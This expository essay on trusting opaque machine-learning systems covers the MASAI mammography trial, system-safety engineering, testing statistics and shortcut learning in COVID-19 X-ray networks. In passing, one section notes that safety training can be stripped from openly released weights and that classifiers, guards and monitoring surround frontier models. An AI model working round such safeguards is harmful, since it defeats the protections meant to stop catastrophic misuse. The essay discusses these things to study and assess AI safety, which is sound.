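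This list is sensible but does not include a threshold. A program can do much better than chance and still be too dangerous for calculating chemotherapy doses. The evidence also supports trust only in cases like those already examined. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

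They are also less consistent about transparency than their argument requires. They first present reliabilism as a way to justify trust without transparency, but later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an opaque program is reliable. According to their *Response to our reviewers*, one of their critics' most prominent concerns was whether reliabilism is a good alternative to transparency.

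Durán and Jongsma also separate believing a result from acting on it. In their example, a reliable program identifies a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both believe the result and put safety first, so the program's accuracy cannot settle which of them is right. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this gap between belief and action in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. They find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

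### The MASAI trial

The best evidence for relying on measured results comes from breast screening. In the MASAI trial, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe both procedures in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

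In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every examination. They could send a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together whether to recall the woman for further tests.

In the other procedure, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were to display only after reading the images themselves. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. The radiologists made the final decision in every case.

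The trial's main question was about interval cancers, which come to light between screenings or within two years of the last one. These include tumours that the radiologists overlooked and fast-growing ones that were not yet visible. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the answer in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The table combines the two papers:

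| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among them | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The researchers counted readings, not hours, so the reduction in working time could be larger or smaller than 44%.

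The researchers did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The rate with AI was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences compatible with the data, ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, calls the difference nonsignificant. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to call the new procedure "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they narrowly could.

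The last row of the table also needs careful interpretation. The rates work out to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Adding the cancers found at screening gives about 420 known cancers with AI and 355 without, although the women were assigned at random and both groups presumably started with similar numbers of cancers. Some of the 65 extra cancers are probably ones that the next screening would have found, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others might never have caused symptoms. Finding either kind raises the percentage in the last row, but finding the second kind leads to needless treatment. Hernström and colleagues offer some reassurance, since 53 of the 76 additional cancers found at screening were invasive and there was no increase in the lowest grade of the most common non-invasive type. Neither paper reports whether fewer women died of breast cancer.

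Even with these reservations, the trial strongly supports London's view. The researchers compared the new procedure with the one it would replace, in ordinary clinics, and counted the cancers each found. They did not need to explain how Transpara calculates its scores to learn that the programme could replace most of its double reading with single reading without finding fewer cancers.

### What the trial measured

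The trial compared two complete procedures, so its results cannot be attributed to Transpara alone. The program gave its top score of 10 to 3,800 examinations, more than three times the number of women the radiologists recalled. Even among the highest-scoring 1%, they recalled only 38.9%. A clinic that used the same program but automatically recalled every woman with a score of 10 would have many more false alarms.

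The researchers also wanted the score to influence the radiologists. Cancer is rare among low scores and more common among high ones, so a radiologist who knows the score should be slower to raise a false alarm when it is low and should search harder when it is high. Two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, added AI to the reading in other ways and found only 4–5% more cancers. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the difference could come from the software or from how the radiologists used it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one such alternative, in which the program acts as an independent third reader and the radiologists read without seeing its results.

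The radiologists may also have changed during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 women, 6.1 cancers were detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. By the end, the figures were 6.4 and 5.0. Hernström and colleagues think the radiologists may have learned to work with the program and come to trust it more. Chance could also explain the shift, but if they are right, the benefit depended partly on months of practice, which no test of the software alone could have measured.

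When software failures left 342 women in the AI group without an analysis, the procedure had radiologists read their images in the standard way. The researchers still counted these women in the AI group, which is the fair way to judge a procedure that will sometimes fail in real use.

### How far the analogy with drugs holds

Doctors can still learn from an old trial of aspirin because the drug's active ingredient has not changed in fifty years. Software changes much faster. The MASAI radiologists used Transpara 1.7, and the developer has since released version 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares the two on past examinations. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, the figures were almost identical, at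 44.5% and 45.0%.

The new version is probably an improvement, but the trial does not directly show its effect on patients. Radiologists had learned what a score of 10 meant under version 1.7. If the new version gives a 10 to different examinations, they may become more or less sceptical of that score.

Equipment and patients vary too. All the MASAI mammograms came from one manufacturer's machines, and the women attended four sites in one part of Sweden. *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves breast cancer screening*, published by Science Media Centre Spain, includes an expert's comment that the radiologists had moderate to high experience, so less experienced ones might not do as well. The developer had calibrated Transpara to put about a tenth of examinations in each score group, but only 7.2% of the women in the AI group received a score of 10. This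 did no obvious harm, but it illustrates that the same score can mean something different in another clinic.

Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models matters to the extent that it hinders carrying good performance over to new settings or helping doctors and models decide well together. In new settings, not knowing how a model works does seem more troublesome than not knowing how a drug works. Doctors who don't know how a drug works can still assume that a new patient's body resembles those in the trial in most relevant ways. Users of a model often don't know which differences are relevant, and a new scanner might matter more than a new country. Studies of a hospital sepsis alert showed how badly performance can carry over.

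The contrast with drugs is still a matter of degree. Bacteria develop resistance to an antibiotic even though its formula never changes, and London points out that patients in clinics often differ from those in trials. Regulators therefore keep monitoring drugs after approval, and supporters of measured results would do the same with models. Researchers have begun to collect such evidence in breast screening. The European panel cites two non-randomised studies in which AI support was associated with 17% and 18% more cancers detected, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* examines the use of AI in the German programme outside a trial.

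Repeated measurement works well only when changes are slow. The first women joined MASAI in April 2021 and the final results appeared in January 2026, long enough for a developer to release several versions. Running a new version on old mammograms is much quicker, but it tests the model without the radiologists. Clinics can also track recall rates and the share of examinations with each score from week to week, but these might not show that the program had started to miss a certain kind of tumour. The interval cancers that would show this can take two years to appear.

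Monitoring also becomes harder once every clinic has adopted the program, because no group without AI is left to compare with. One remedy is to keep sending a random sample of low-scoring examinations to a second radiologist. This adds back a little of the saved work but gives a continuing estimate of what a single reader misses.

### Uses that suit this view

Breast screening is close to an ideal case for relying on measured results. Biopsies and later diagnoses reveal most mistakes. Cancer is common enough for a large trial to count, and radiologists can correct the procedure if the counts get worse. A missed cancer can be fatal, but no screening programme avoids every miss. Under standard double reading, about a quarter of the known cancers were interval cancers. It therefore makes sense to compare two error rates, both of which a trial can measure.

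Bail decisions fit this view less well because a court can count mistakes only among the defendants it releases. If a judge follows a high risk score and keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released.

Other outcomes are measurable but too rare for a trial to give a reliable rate. No affordable trial would last long enough to confirm that an aircraft system fails no more than once in many millions of flying hours. Some failures are unacceptable even once. Amodei worries about a seizure of power, for example. If the first one were irreversible, a plan to measure how often it happens and then fix the problem would be of little use.

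General-purpose language models pose a different problem for London's approach, which requires a stated use. If researchers ran a good trial of a language model that summarises hospital letters, with doctors checking the summaries, the hospital could reasonably rely on the result. But the trial would reveal very little about the advice the model would give a suicidal patient.

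## The view that the whole system must be assessed

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), written by a committee of engineers and computer scientists, compares an image-recognition model's accuracy with a common target for systems whose failure could kill people. The model labels 97.0% of the pictures in a standard benchmark correctly, while the target is an error rate of one in a billion. The committee writes that existing machine-learning methods cannot close this gap alone. Safety engineers must therefore design systems that meet the target even though their learned components do not.

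On this view, people should plan for a model's mistakes, as they do for burst tyres and tired pilots. They still want to know how often the model is wrong and, if possible, why, but they decide whether to use it based on what the rest of the system does when the model makes a mistake.

### Accuracy per picture and failures per hour

The two numbers the committee contrasts have different units. The 97.0%, which the committee took from a 2019 paper, is a share of pictures, while safety targets usually count failures per hour of use. In aviation, a failure that would prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely should not happen even once in the working life of all aircraft of its type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put that working life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes, which gives a target of roughly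 one such failure in a billion hours.

Nobody can work out how often a car will fail to brake for pedestrians from its model's error rate on single pictures without knowing how the system uses the pictures. Suppose the car's camera takes ten pictures a second, and the model misses a pedestrian in 3% of them. If a pedestrian were always in view, the model would make more than 1,000 misses an hour, but one miss does little harm if the next picture corrects it a tenth of a second later. If the car failed to brake only after six misses in a row, and each miss were independent of the others, the chance of missing the pedestrian in any given six consecutive pictures would be 0.03⁶, or less than one in a billion. In practice, glare that hides the pedestrian in one picture will probably hide her in the next, so the real chance could be far higher.

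A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how much depends on how a system combines its sensor readings. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the radar on an Uber self-driving car detected a woman walking a bicycle 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, and its laser sensor detected her soon afterwards. But the software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and the object-tracking program never determined her path. The car would have scored well on a test that measured only whether its sensors had detected something.

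A model with high average accuracy can also fail in the cases that matter most. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes the committee member Thomas Dietterich, who says that machine-learning researchers usually focus on average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. For example, a model could be right 99.9% of the time and still miss almost every pedestrian in a wheelchair.

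The National Academies committee defines risk by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and considers a system safe when its risk is below what society tolerates. The target of one in a billion therefore does not apply to every system, and traffic lights can meet a lower standard than an aircraft's flight controls.

The committee suggests several ways to build a tolerable system around a fallible model. A car could carry radar and laser sensors that work when the camera's object recognition fails. The model could output an estimate of its uncertainty, so that the car slows down and takes more pictures when the estimate is high. Engineers could also restrict the operating domain (the stated conditions under which a system may run) to dry motorways in daylight, for instance.

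The committee still wants developers to redesign learned components so that they keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operating domain, and it wants better ways to trace an error to its cause. It studied only physical systems such as vehicles, medical robots and power grids, so its conclusions do not necessarily apply to chatbots.

### Moving trust to simpler parts

Bloomfield and Rushby go further in moving trust away from the model. They use "assurance" to mean justifying a claim that a system will rarely or never do certain harmful things. When "rarely" means once in a billion hours, tests alone cannot justify the claim, because nobody could run enough of them. Aircraft engineers therefore also rely on understanding the design. They specify what each critical component must do, examine how it does it, and become confident that the design contains few or no faults. A feasible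 amount of testing can then support the claim.

This procedure does not work for a learned component. As the National Academies committee points out, the component's only specification is its set of training examples, so engineers have no written statement of what it should do in every case. They also cannot inspect a large network to find the situations its training did not cover. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the claim of safety should rest on parts of the system that engineers can understand almost completely. They agree with Amodei and Rudin that good test results are not enough, but they argue that people need not understand the model itself.

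They distinguish a fault, such as a design mistake or a broken sensor, from the error it causes, which is a wrong value inside the system. A failure occurs when the system then behaves in a way it should not. Engineers can intervene at each stage:

| Strategy | Aim | Railway example | Bloomfield and Rushby's verdict for learned components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault avoidance | Build a system with few or no faults | Engineers verify the signalling software before anyone uses it | Cannot be the main strategy at present |
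| Fault tolerance | Correct an error before it causes a failure | A second speed sensor exposes a faulty reading | A key strategy, if engineers can define what counts as an error |
| Failure management and resilience | Make failures safe, and recover from those that are not | A faulty train stops and leaves service; after a crash, the operator revises the signalling | Useful where some failures are acceptable |

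The last strategy offers little protection against the kind of disaster that worries Amodei, because nobody can recover from an irreversible failure. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using its methods against such disasters only to detect near misses and give early warning.

Fault tolerance usually requires a guard, a separate component that checks the model's output and can block or replace it. For example, if a model flies a drone that must stay inside a certain airspace, a conventional navigation program can check the drone's position and take over if it is about to leave. Engineers can verify that program without knowing anything about the model's weights. This justifies the claim that the drone will stay inside the airspace, but not that it will deliver its parcel or avoid a bird.

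Engineers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard possible. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a driverless shuttle bus, which needs a sophisticated model to detect cars and pedestrians if it shares the road with them, but not if it runs on a separate track.

Most cars cannot have a separate track. A guard that prevents collisions with pedestrians has to detect them, and software usually needs another learned model to do that. A simple emergency brake can do without one, but it covers only some kinds of accident and may stop the car abruptly and needlessly. It is therefore hard to say whether a guard that depends on a learned model can be good enough, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not claim to have settled the question.

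Bloomfield and Rushby call their approach the dependability perspective. In the pure form of this approach, engineers argue that a system is safe without relying on the model at all. They contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, whose supporters try to justify confidence in the model itself through careful training, fine-tuning, internal restrictions and automated checks. Bloomfield and Rushby expect real projects to fall between the two, with safety arguments that rely on the model to varying degrees. They describe proposals for AI with guaranteed safety as speculative.

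Applying the dependability perspective is expensive. For the most critical aircraft software, assurance typically costs more than development. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that some AI developers warn of catastrophic risks but rely mainly on red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. They argue that if the risks are as serious as these developers suggest, the evidence of safety should be far stronger.

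Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that many uses do not need such strong proof. A hospital would gain little by demanding the same proof for breast-screening software as for an autopilot, because a trial such as MASAI can measure the software's results directly.

### Accidents in which every part works

The dangers discussed so far come from a model's mistakes. Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at MIT, has long argued that such failures are only part of the problem. The trade magazine *Control* quotes her as saying, "Increasingly, accidents are occurring even though nothing failed." She attributes these accidents to flaws in system design and in how components interact. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, she called for explanations of accidents that go beyond blame and include social and organisational causes.

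Her discipline, system safety, starts with hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to an accident if conditions around the system are bad enough. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) quotes her definition of system safety as "the management of hazards", which includes finding, eliminating and controlling them.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's lessons to AI. The first is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The drone can stay inside a well-guarded block of airspace even if its model is erratic, so high reliability is not necessary. A program that American health care providers used to choose patients for extra care shows why it is not enough.

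*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes the case. The program's developers needed a measure of how ill each patient was, and used the cost of the patient's care. But Black patients in the United States spend far less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. The developers were concerned about bias but did not recognise it in the measure they had chosen. A more accurate forecast of costs would not have helped, because the mistake was using cost to measure need.

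The hazard can also arise between a machine and its user. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove into a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the lorry's white side against the bright sky. Federal investigators accepted that both drivers had made errors, but found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a lorry crossing the car's path, and that its design allowed drivers to stop paying attention for long periods. Either limitation might have been tolerable alone, because an attentive driver could have braked for the lorry, and an inattentive one would have been safer on a road without crossing traffic.

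Dobbe uses Leveson's account of control to look for such combinations in advance. Whoever or whatever controls a process needs a goal that includes the limits it must respect, a way to act, a way to observe the results, and a model of how the process works. Here a "model" can be a driver's idea of what Autopilot can do, and accidents often happen when that idea is wrong.

His most serious example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly on the basis of a risk-classification system. Many families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. Dobbe argues that nobody had included the effects of a false accusation in the model of the process, and that doing so would have shown the obvious need for a proper way to contest a decision. He may overestimate the effect of such an analysis, since an agency determined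 to be harsh could have ignored it. But a lower error rate alone would have left each wrongly accused family without adequate protection.

Organisations can create hazards long before anyone uses a machine. Kroll and colleagues attribute part of the Boeing 737 MAX disaster to business pressure. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. It worked differently in the MAX, pilots were unaware of key differences, and fatal crashes followed. London would want a developer to check evidence like the tanker's record again for the new use.

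People who assess whole systems disagree about how much attention the model itself deserves. Bloomfield and Rushby also cite the MAX as a failure of interaction, but they concentrate on errors by learned components because these are still so common. Kroll and colleagues are more suspicious of technical remedies, including the filters and guards that Bloomfield and Rushby favour. They worry that such remedies shift responsibility to front-line developers or users while the organisation's incentives stay the same. The health care program supports this worry, because a guard that checked its cost forecasts would have approved them. But in the Uber crash, an independent brake that reacted to any obstacle might have helped, whatever the company's incentives.

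Most of the evidence for this wider view comes from investigations after accidents. Investigators who look for organisational failings in a company that has just had a disaster will usually find some, but they seldom examine similar companies that had no disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby cite more useful evidence from Jatho and colleagues, who applied STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis, to a system that monitors drug prescriptions and a face-recognition system used in criminal justice. They found previously unrecognised hazards in both. The method can therefore reveal problems before an accident happens, though this work does not show how many accidents it prevents.

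A system also has no natural boundary. An analyst of the Dutch scandal could include the benefits office, the courts, parliament and the newspapers, and keep adding to the list indefinitely. Dobbe suggests including the conditions that contribute to accidents and that the designers have some control over. This limit is sensible for designers, but other people must then take responsibility for whatever lies outside it.

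### Two meanings of "holistic"

The National Academies committee wants universities to teach engineers a "holistic systems perspective", which includes security and how people and machines work together. AI researchers also use "holistic" in a narrower sense, to mean testing one model in many ways. Stanford University's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) scores language models on qualities such as accuracy, fairness, toxicity and efficiency over a wide range of tasks. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso and colleagues, 2023) combines five measures, including accuracy and resistance to deliberate attack, into one reliability score.

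These tests give a much fuller picture of a model than accuracy alone, since a model that is accurate but easily fooled would do badly on some of them. But Kroll and colleagues count scores for fairness, robustness and even "safety" as properties of a component, which are necessary for responsible design but do not establish that the system is safe. No test of Transpara alone could distinguish a clinic where radiologists make the final decision from one that automatically recalls every woman with a score of 10.

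### Whether safety can belong to a model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument about language models in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. They were mainly concerned with misuse. A criminal might ask a model for an email that warns an employee about an urgent deadline and tells her to click on a link. The text could come from any office. Only the page behind the link is malicious, and the criminal never shows it to the model. A developer could block every such request only by making the model refuse to write ordinary emails too. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences outside the model, in email scanners and lists of dangerous websites.

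They recognise a few exceptions. For example, they think developers should train models to refuse to make sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user intends. They also say their argument applies less strongly to accidents than to misuse.

The harder cases involve knowledge or skills that could help someone cause a catastrophe. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor played down the danger that models would help terrorists make pathogens, arguing that the information was already on the internet and that the hard part was the laboratory work. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now say their most powerful models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. The companies say they rely on programs called classifiers to block dangerous outputs and on security measures to keep extremists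 from stealing the weights.

If the companies are right, the model's abilities matter, but so does everything around it. A terrorist who must get past a classifier faces an obstacle that one who has stolen the weights does not. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists further protections around an advanced model, such as identity checks, output monitoring and procedures for responding to incidents. It argues that these can interact in ways that analysing each one separately would not reveal.

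Openly released weights are the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's classifiers or monitoring, and a skilled user can often remove its safety training with moderate effort. Every user can build a different system, so there is no longer a single one to assess. A developer deciding whether to publish the weights has to ask what people could do with the model in any of those systems, which is largely a question about the model. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

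Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people should compare the danger of a new model with what is already possible without it. An open model adds little risk if criminals have equally good tools or if existing defences would stop them. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they warn that attempts to keep dangerous models from spreading are brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint. They would rather spread defences across society. Bloomfield and Rushby add a reason to doubt that secrecy will be enough, which is that a developer can train a new model on the outputs of another and copy much of its ability without obtaining the weights.

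This answer is convincing for phishing, because email scanners already exist and also stop messages written by people. It is less convincing for a new pathogen, because vaccines and better controls on laboratory supplies could take years, whereas a developer can publish weights in a day and cannot take them back. There is good reason to start building defences across society now, but that does not show that a developer can safely release a dangerous model before they are ready.

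*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes deciding how openly to release each model by assessing both its demonstrated safety and the risks of its context. This approach would be hardest to apply to a general-purpose model, because its developer cannot list all the uses people will find for it. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a narrower system is easier to protect. For example, a medical adviser built on a language model has no need to answer questions about chemical weapons, so its designers can block all such questions.

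## How much testing can establish

The number of tests limits what passing them can establish, even when the testers do everything right. A model that fails on average once in every 10,000 uses will get through 1,000 tests without a failure about nine times out of ten.

### What 1,000 clean tests show

Let p be the unknown chance that a model fails on any one use. If the tests are independent of one another and come from the same mix of inputs as real use, the chance of passing one test is 1 − p, and the chance of passing all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper limit for p, statisticians look for the failure rate that would leave only a 5% chance of a clean result:

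(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes all 1,000 tests, the testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than 3/1,000, or 0.3%. A model with exactly that rate would pass all 1,000 about one time in 20, and a worse model would pass less often. The true rate may be much lower, but these tests give no evidence of that.

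A failure rate of 0.3% would hardly matter in a program that sorts holiday photographs, but at that rate a chatbot that answered a million questions a day would fail 3,000 times a day. To lower the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.3% to 0.03%, testers need 10,000 tests without a failure instead of 1,000. A single failure among the 1,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.47%.

### A billion hours

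The target for the most critical aircraft systems, about one failure in a billion hours, is far beyond such tests. Bloomfield and Rushby start from a slightly different rule. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about 50–50. One way to reach this result is to treat all failure rates as equally likely beforehand, which gives

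chance of m more clean hours = n / (n + m)

When m equals n, the probability is one half. So to have an even chance of a billion clean hours, engineers would have to test the system for a billion hours, or about 115,000 years. Running 1,000 copies day and night would still take more than a century. The 3/n rule uses 95% confidence, so it would require three times as much testing.

Driverless cars seem to have an easier target. Bloomfield and Rushby put the rate of fatal accidents on American roads at a little over 10 per billion miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car has no more than one per billion miles, a company would need 3 billion miles without a fatal accident. A fleet of 10,000 cars averaging 30 miles an hour around the clock could cover that in about 14 months.

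But the public may want more than a tenfold improvement. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that 320 deaths a year from driverless cars would be a disaster in Germany, although about 3,200 people die on its roads each year. Bloomfield and Rushby think the target could plausibly be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers. Testing for a 1,000-fold improvement would take the same fleet more than a century of driving.

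### Credit for understanding the design

Aircraft makers meet the billion-hour target because they know a great deal about a system before they test it. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that engineers have examined a design closely enough to be 95% confident that it contains no faults. If the system then runs for n hours without failing, they can expect it to run for about 10n more hours without failing. This estimate uses conservative Bayesian inference, which is based on the worst case for any fault that might remain.

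A simplified version shows where the extra credit comes from. Let c be the engineers' confidence that the system has no dangerous fault, and let h be the chance that a fault, if there is one, stays hidden for n hours. The chance that it stays hidden for 11n hours is then h¹¹. After n clean hours,

chance of failure in the next 10n hours = (1 − c) × (h − h¹¹) / (c + (1 − c) × h)

Because h is unknown, a cautious engineer uses the value that gives the highest chance of failure. That value is intermediate, because a fault that caused frequent failures would have appeared in the tests, and one that caused very few would probably stay hidden for a long time. The chance of failure is then at most about 4% if c is 95%, 40% if c is 50%, and 72% if c is 20%.

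Engineers who are 95% confident in a design would put its chance of failure at no more than 5% before any testing, so most of the reassurance comes from their initial confidence. If they have overestimated how well they understand the design, a feasible amount of testing may not reveal the mistake.

Engineers also don't need evidence for a billion hours when a new aircraft enters service. Only a few copies fly in the first year, so confidence in 100,000 hours without failure may be enough. With the tenfold credit, that takes 10,000 hours of tests, which ten copies could complete in six weeks. A first year without failures then supports flying a larger fleet in the second. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping.

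The safety engineer Philip Koopman objects to bootstrapping when it rests only on tests and growing experience, but accepts it when engineers had good reason for confidence at the start. Bootstrapping exposes the first passengers to more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this ethical as long as the risk is tolerable at every stage.

Engineers can give an opaque model much less of this credit. They cannot check its weights for design faults as they would check a conventional program, and they often already know that it has some. If an image classifier gets 3% of pictures wrong, nobody can be 95% confident that it is free of faults. Engineers could make a narrower claim, such as that it never mistakes a red light for a green one, but they would need a reason besides the tests to believe it.

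Without such a reason, they have only the formula n / (n + m), which gives a one in 11 chance that the next 10n hours will be clean. For a 90% chance of a clean next stage, a company could make that stage at most one-ninth as long as all the running so far.

### Tests that do not represent use

These calculations assume that the tests are a random sample of real use. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this assumption is very hard to meet, even for a target as modest as one failure in 1,000. Testers must know how often each kind of input occurs, choose tests in the same proportions and reproduce the real surroundings. They must also judge every result correctly and have reason to think that the future will resemble the past.

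*Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026), a report for the New Lines Institute, describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. When the traffic signals stopped working, a number of Waymo's driverless cars froze in the streets with their hazard lights on. The company's remote operators appear to have been overwhelmed, and it halted its service for the day. Millions of miles on streets with working signals provide good evidence about ordinary driving, but almost none about a day when many cars need help at once.

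A more basic weakness of held-out tests is that their data usually come from the same source as the training data, so a pattern that exists only in that source will help the model in both training and testing. Geirhos (2020) calls a decision rule a "shortcut" if it does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real use. The network in the tank story, which relied on the weather, had learned a shortcut. A better-documented case comes from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

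### The COVID-19 X-ray networks

In 2020 many research groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee suspected that the networks had learned to tell where an image came from (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2021). Several groups had taken all their images of infected patients from one source and all their other images from another.

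DeGrave and colleagues assembled a collection like those the groups had used. It had 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, gathered from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 X-rays of other patients from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the letter that marks the patient's left or right side, was a nearly perfect clue to the diagnosis. They built a second collection from one region of Spain, with 1,596 COVID-19 images from several hospitals and 96,270 other images from one hospital.

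They trained networks on each collection and tested them on both. DeGrave (2024) reports the scores in his doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, on the same scale that Caruana's team used for pneumonia, where guessing scores 0.5. The networks scored above 0.99 on held-out images from the collection they were trained on, and between 0.70 and 0.76 on the other collection. Nine other network designs also lost accuracy on images from new hospitals.

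To find out what the networks relied on, the researchers edited the images. They swapped the side markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of nearly 280 for the infected one. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had so large an effect. Moving an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 images, raised the odds about 700-fold. No doctor would diagnose a lung infection from side markers or shoulder position. These figures come from individual images, so the typical effect may be smaller.

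The test on the other collection exposed the problem, but it probably still overstated what the networks could do, because some shortcuts work in more than one place. Infected and uninfected patients were positioned differently in both collections, for instance. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease. A network that does well at a second hospital could still be relying on a shortcut.

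Later work suggests that careful data collection prevents some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks built to detect particular shortcuts, which found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain shortcuts that nobody searched for. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025), the problem is not limited to COVID-19 or to certain network designs, and more data will not necessarily help, although more accurately labelled and less biased data can. The paper offers software for checking a collection before training. Janizek had drawn a similar lesson from the original study, telling Physics World in *Machine-learning models that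 detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that changing the architecture had a limited effect, whereas collecting better data had a "very sizable impact".

### Equal scores and different models

The wrong pattern improved predictions on the X-ray data, so networks of every design tended to learn it. The same is true of the pneumonia records that made asthma look protective. In other cases, the data don't determine which pattern a model will learn. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but may behave differently elsewhere.

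If every borrower in a bank's records pays exactly a third of their income in rent, a formula that subtracts 0.06 × income from the risk will give the same scores as one that subtracts 0.18 × rent (with both amounts in tens of thousands). Testing on held-out records from the same set could not distinguish the two formulas. For an applicant who earns 60,000 and owns a home outright, the income formula would subtract 0.36 and the rent formula would subtract nothing. Which formula the bank ends up with may depend on the coefficients' starting values in training.

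D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image-recognition networks that differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. On the standard test, the networks averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. When the same photographs were heavily pixelated, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's score on the standard test barely predicted its score on the pixelated photographs, so a developer could not have used the standard test to find the network that handled them best.

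Larger networks that had first trained on many more photographs scored far higher on pixelated pictures, averaging 55.5%. But they were still not interchangeable, since their scores on low-contrast pictures varied by 1.9 points, compared with 0.2 or less on the standard test.

The medical experiments were smaller. One tested ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease, again identical except for the random starting values in their last stage of training. The networks differed more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. There were only 287 such images, but the researchers calculated that the small sample was unlikely to explain the difference. In a similar experiment with ten networks for skin conditions, accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall. The variation was larger than chance would readily explain for only one of the four types checked.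 That result could be luck, since four types were checked, and the researchers describe it as exploratory.

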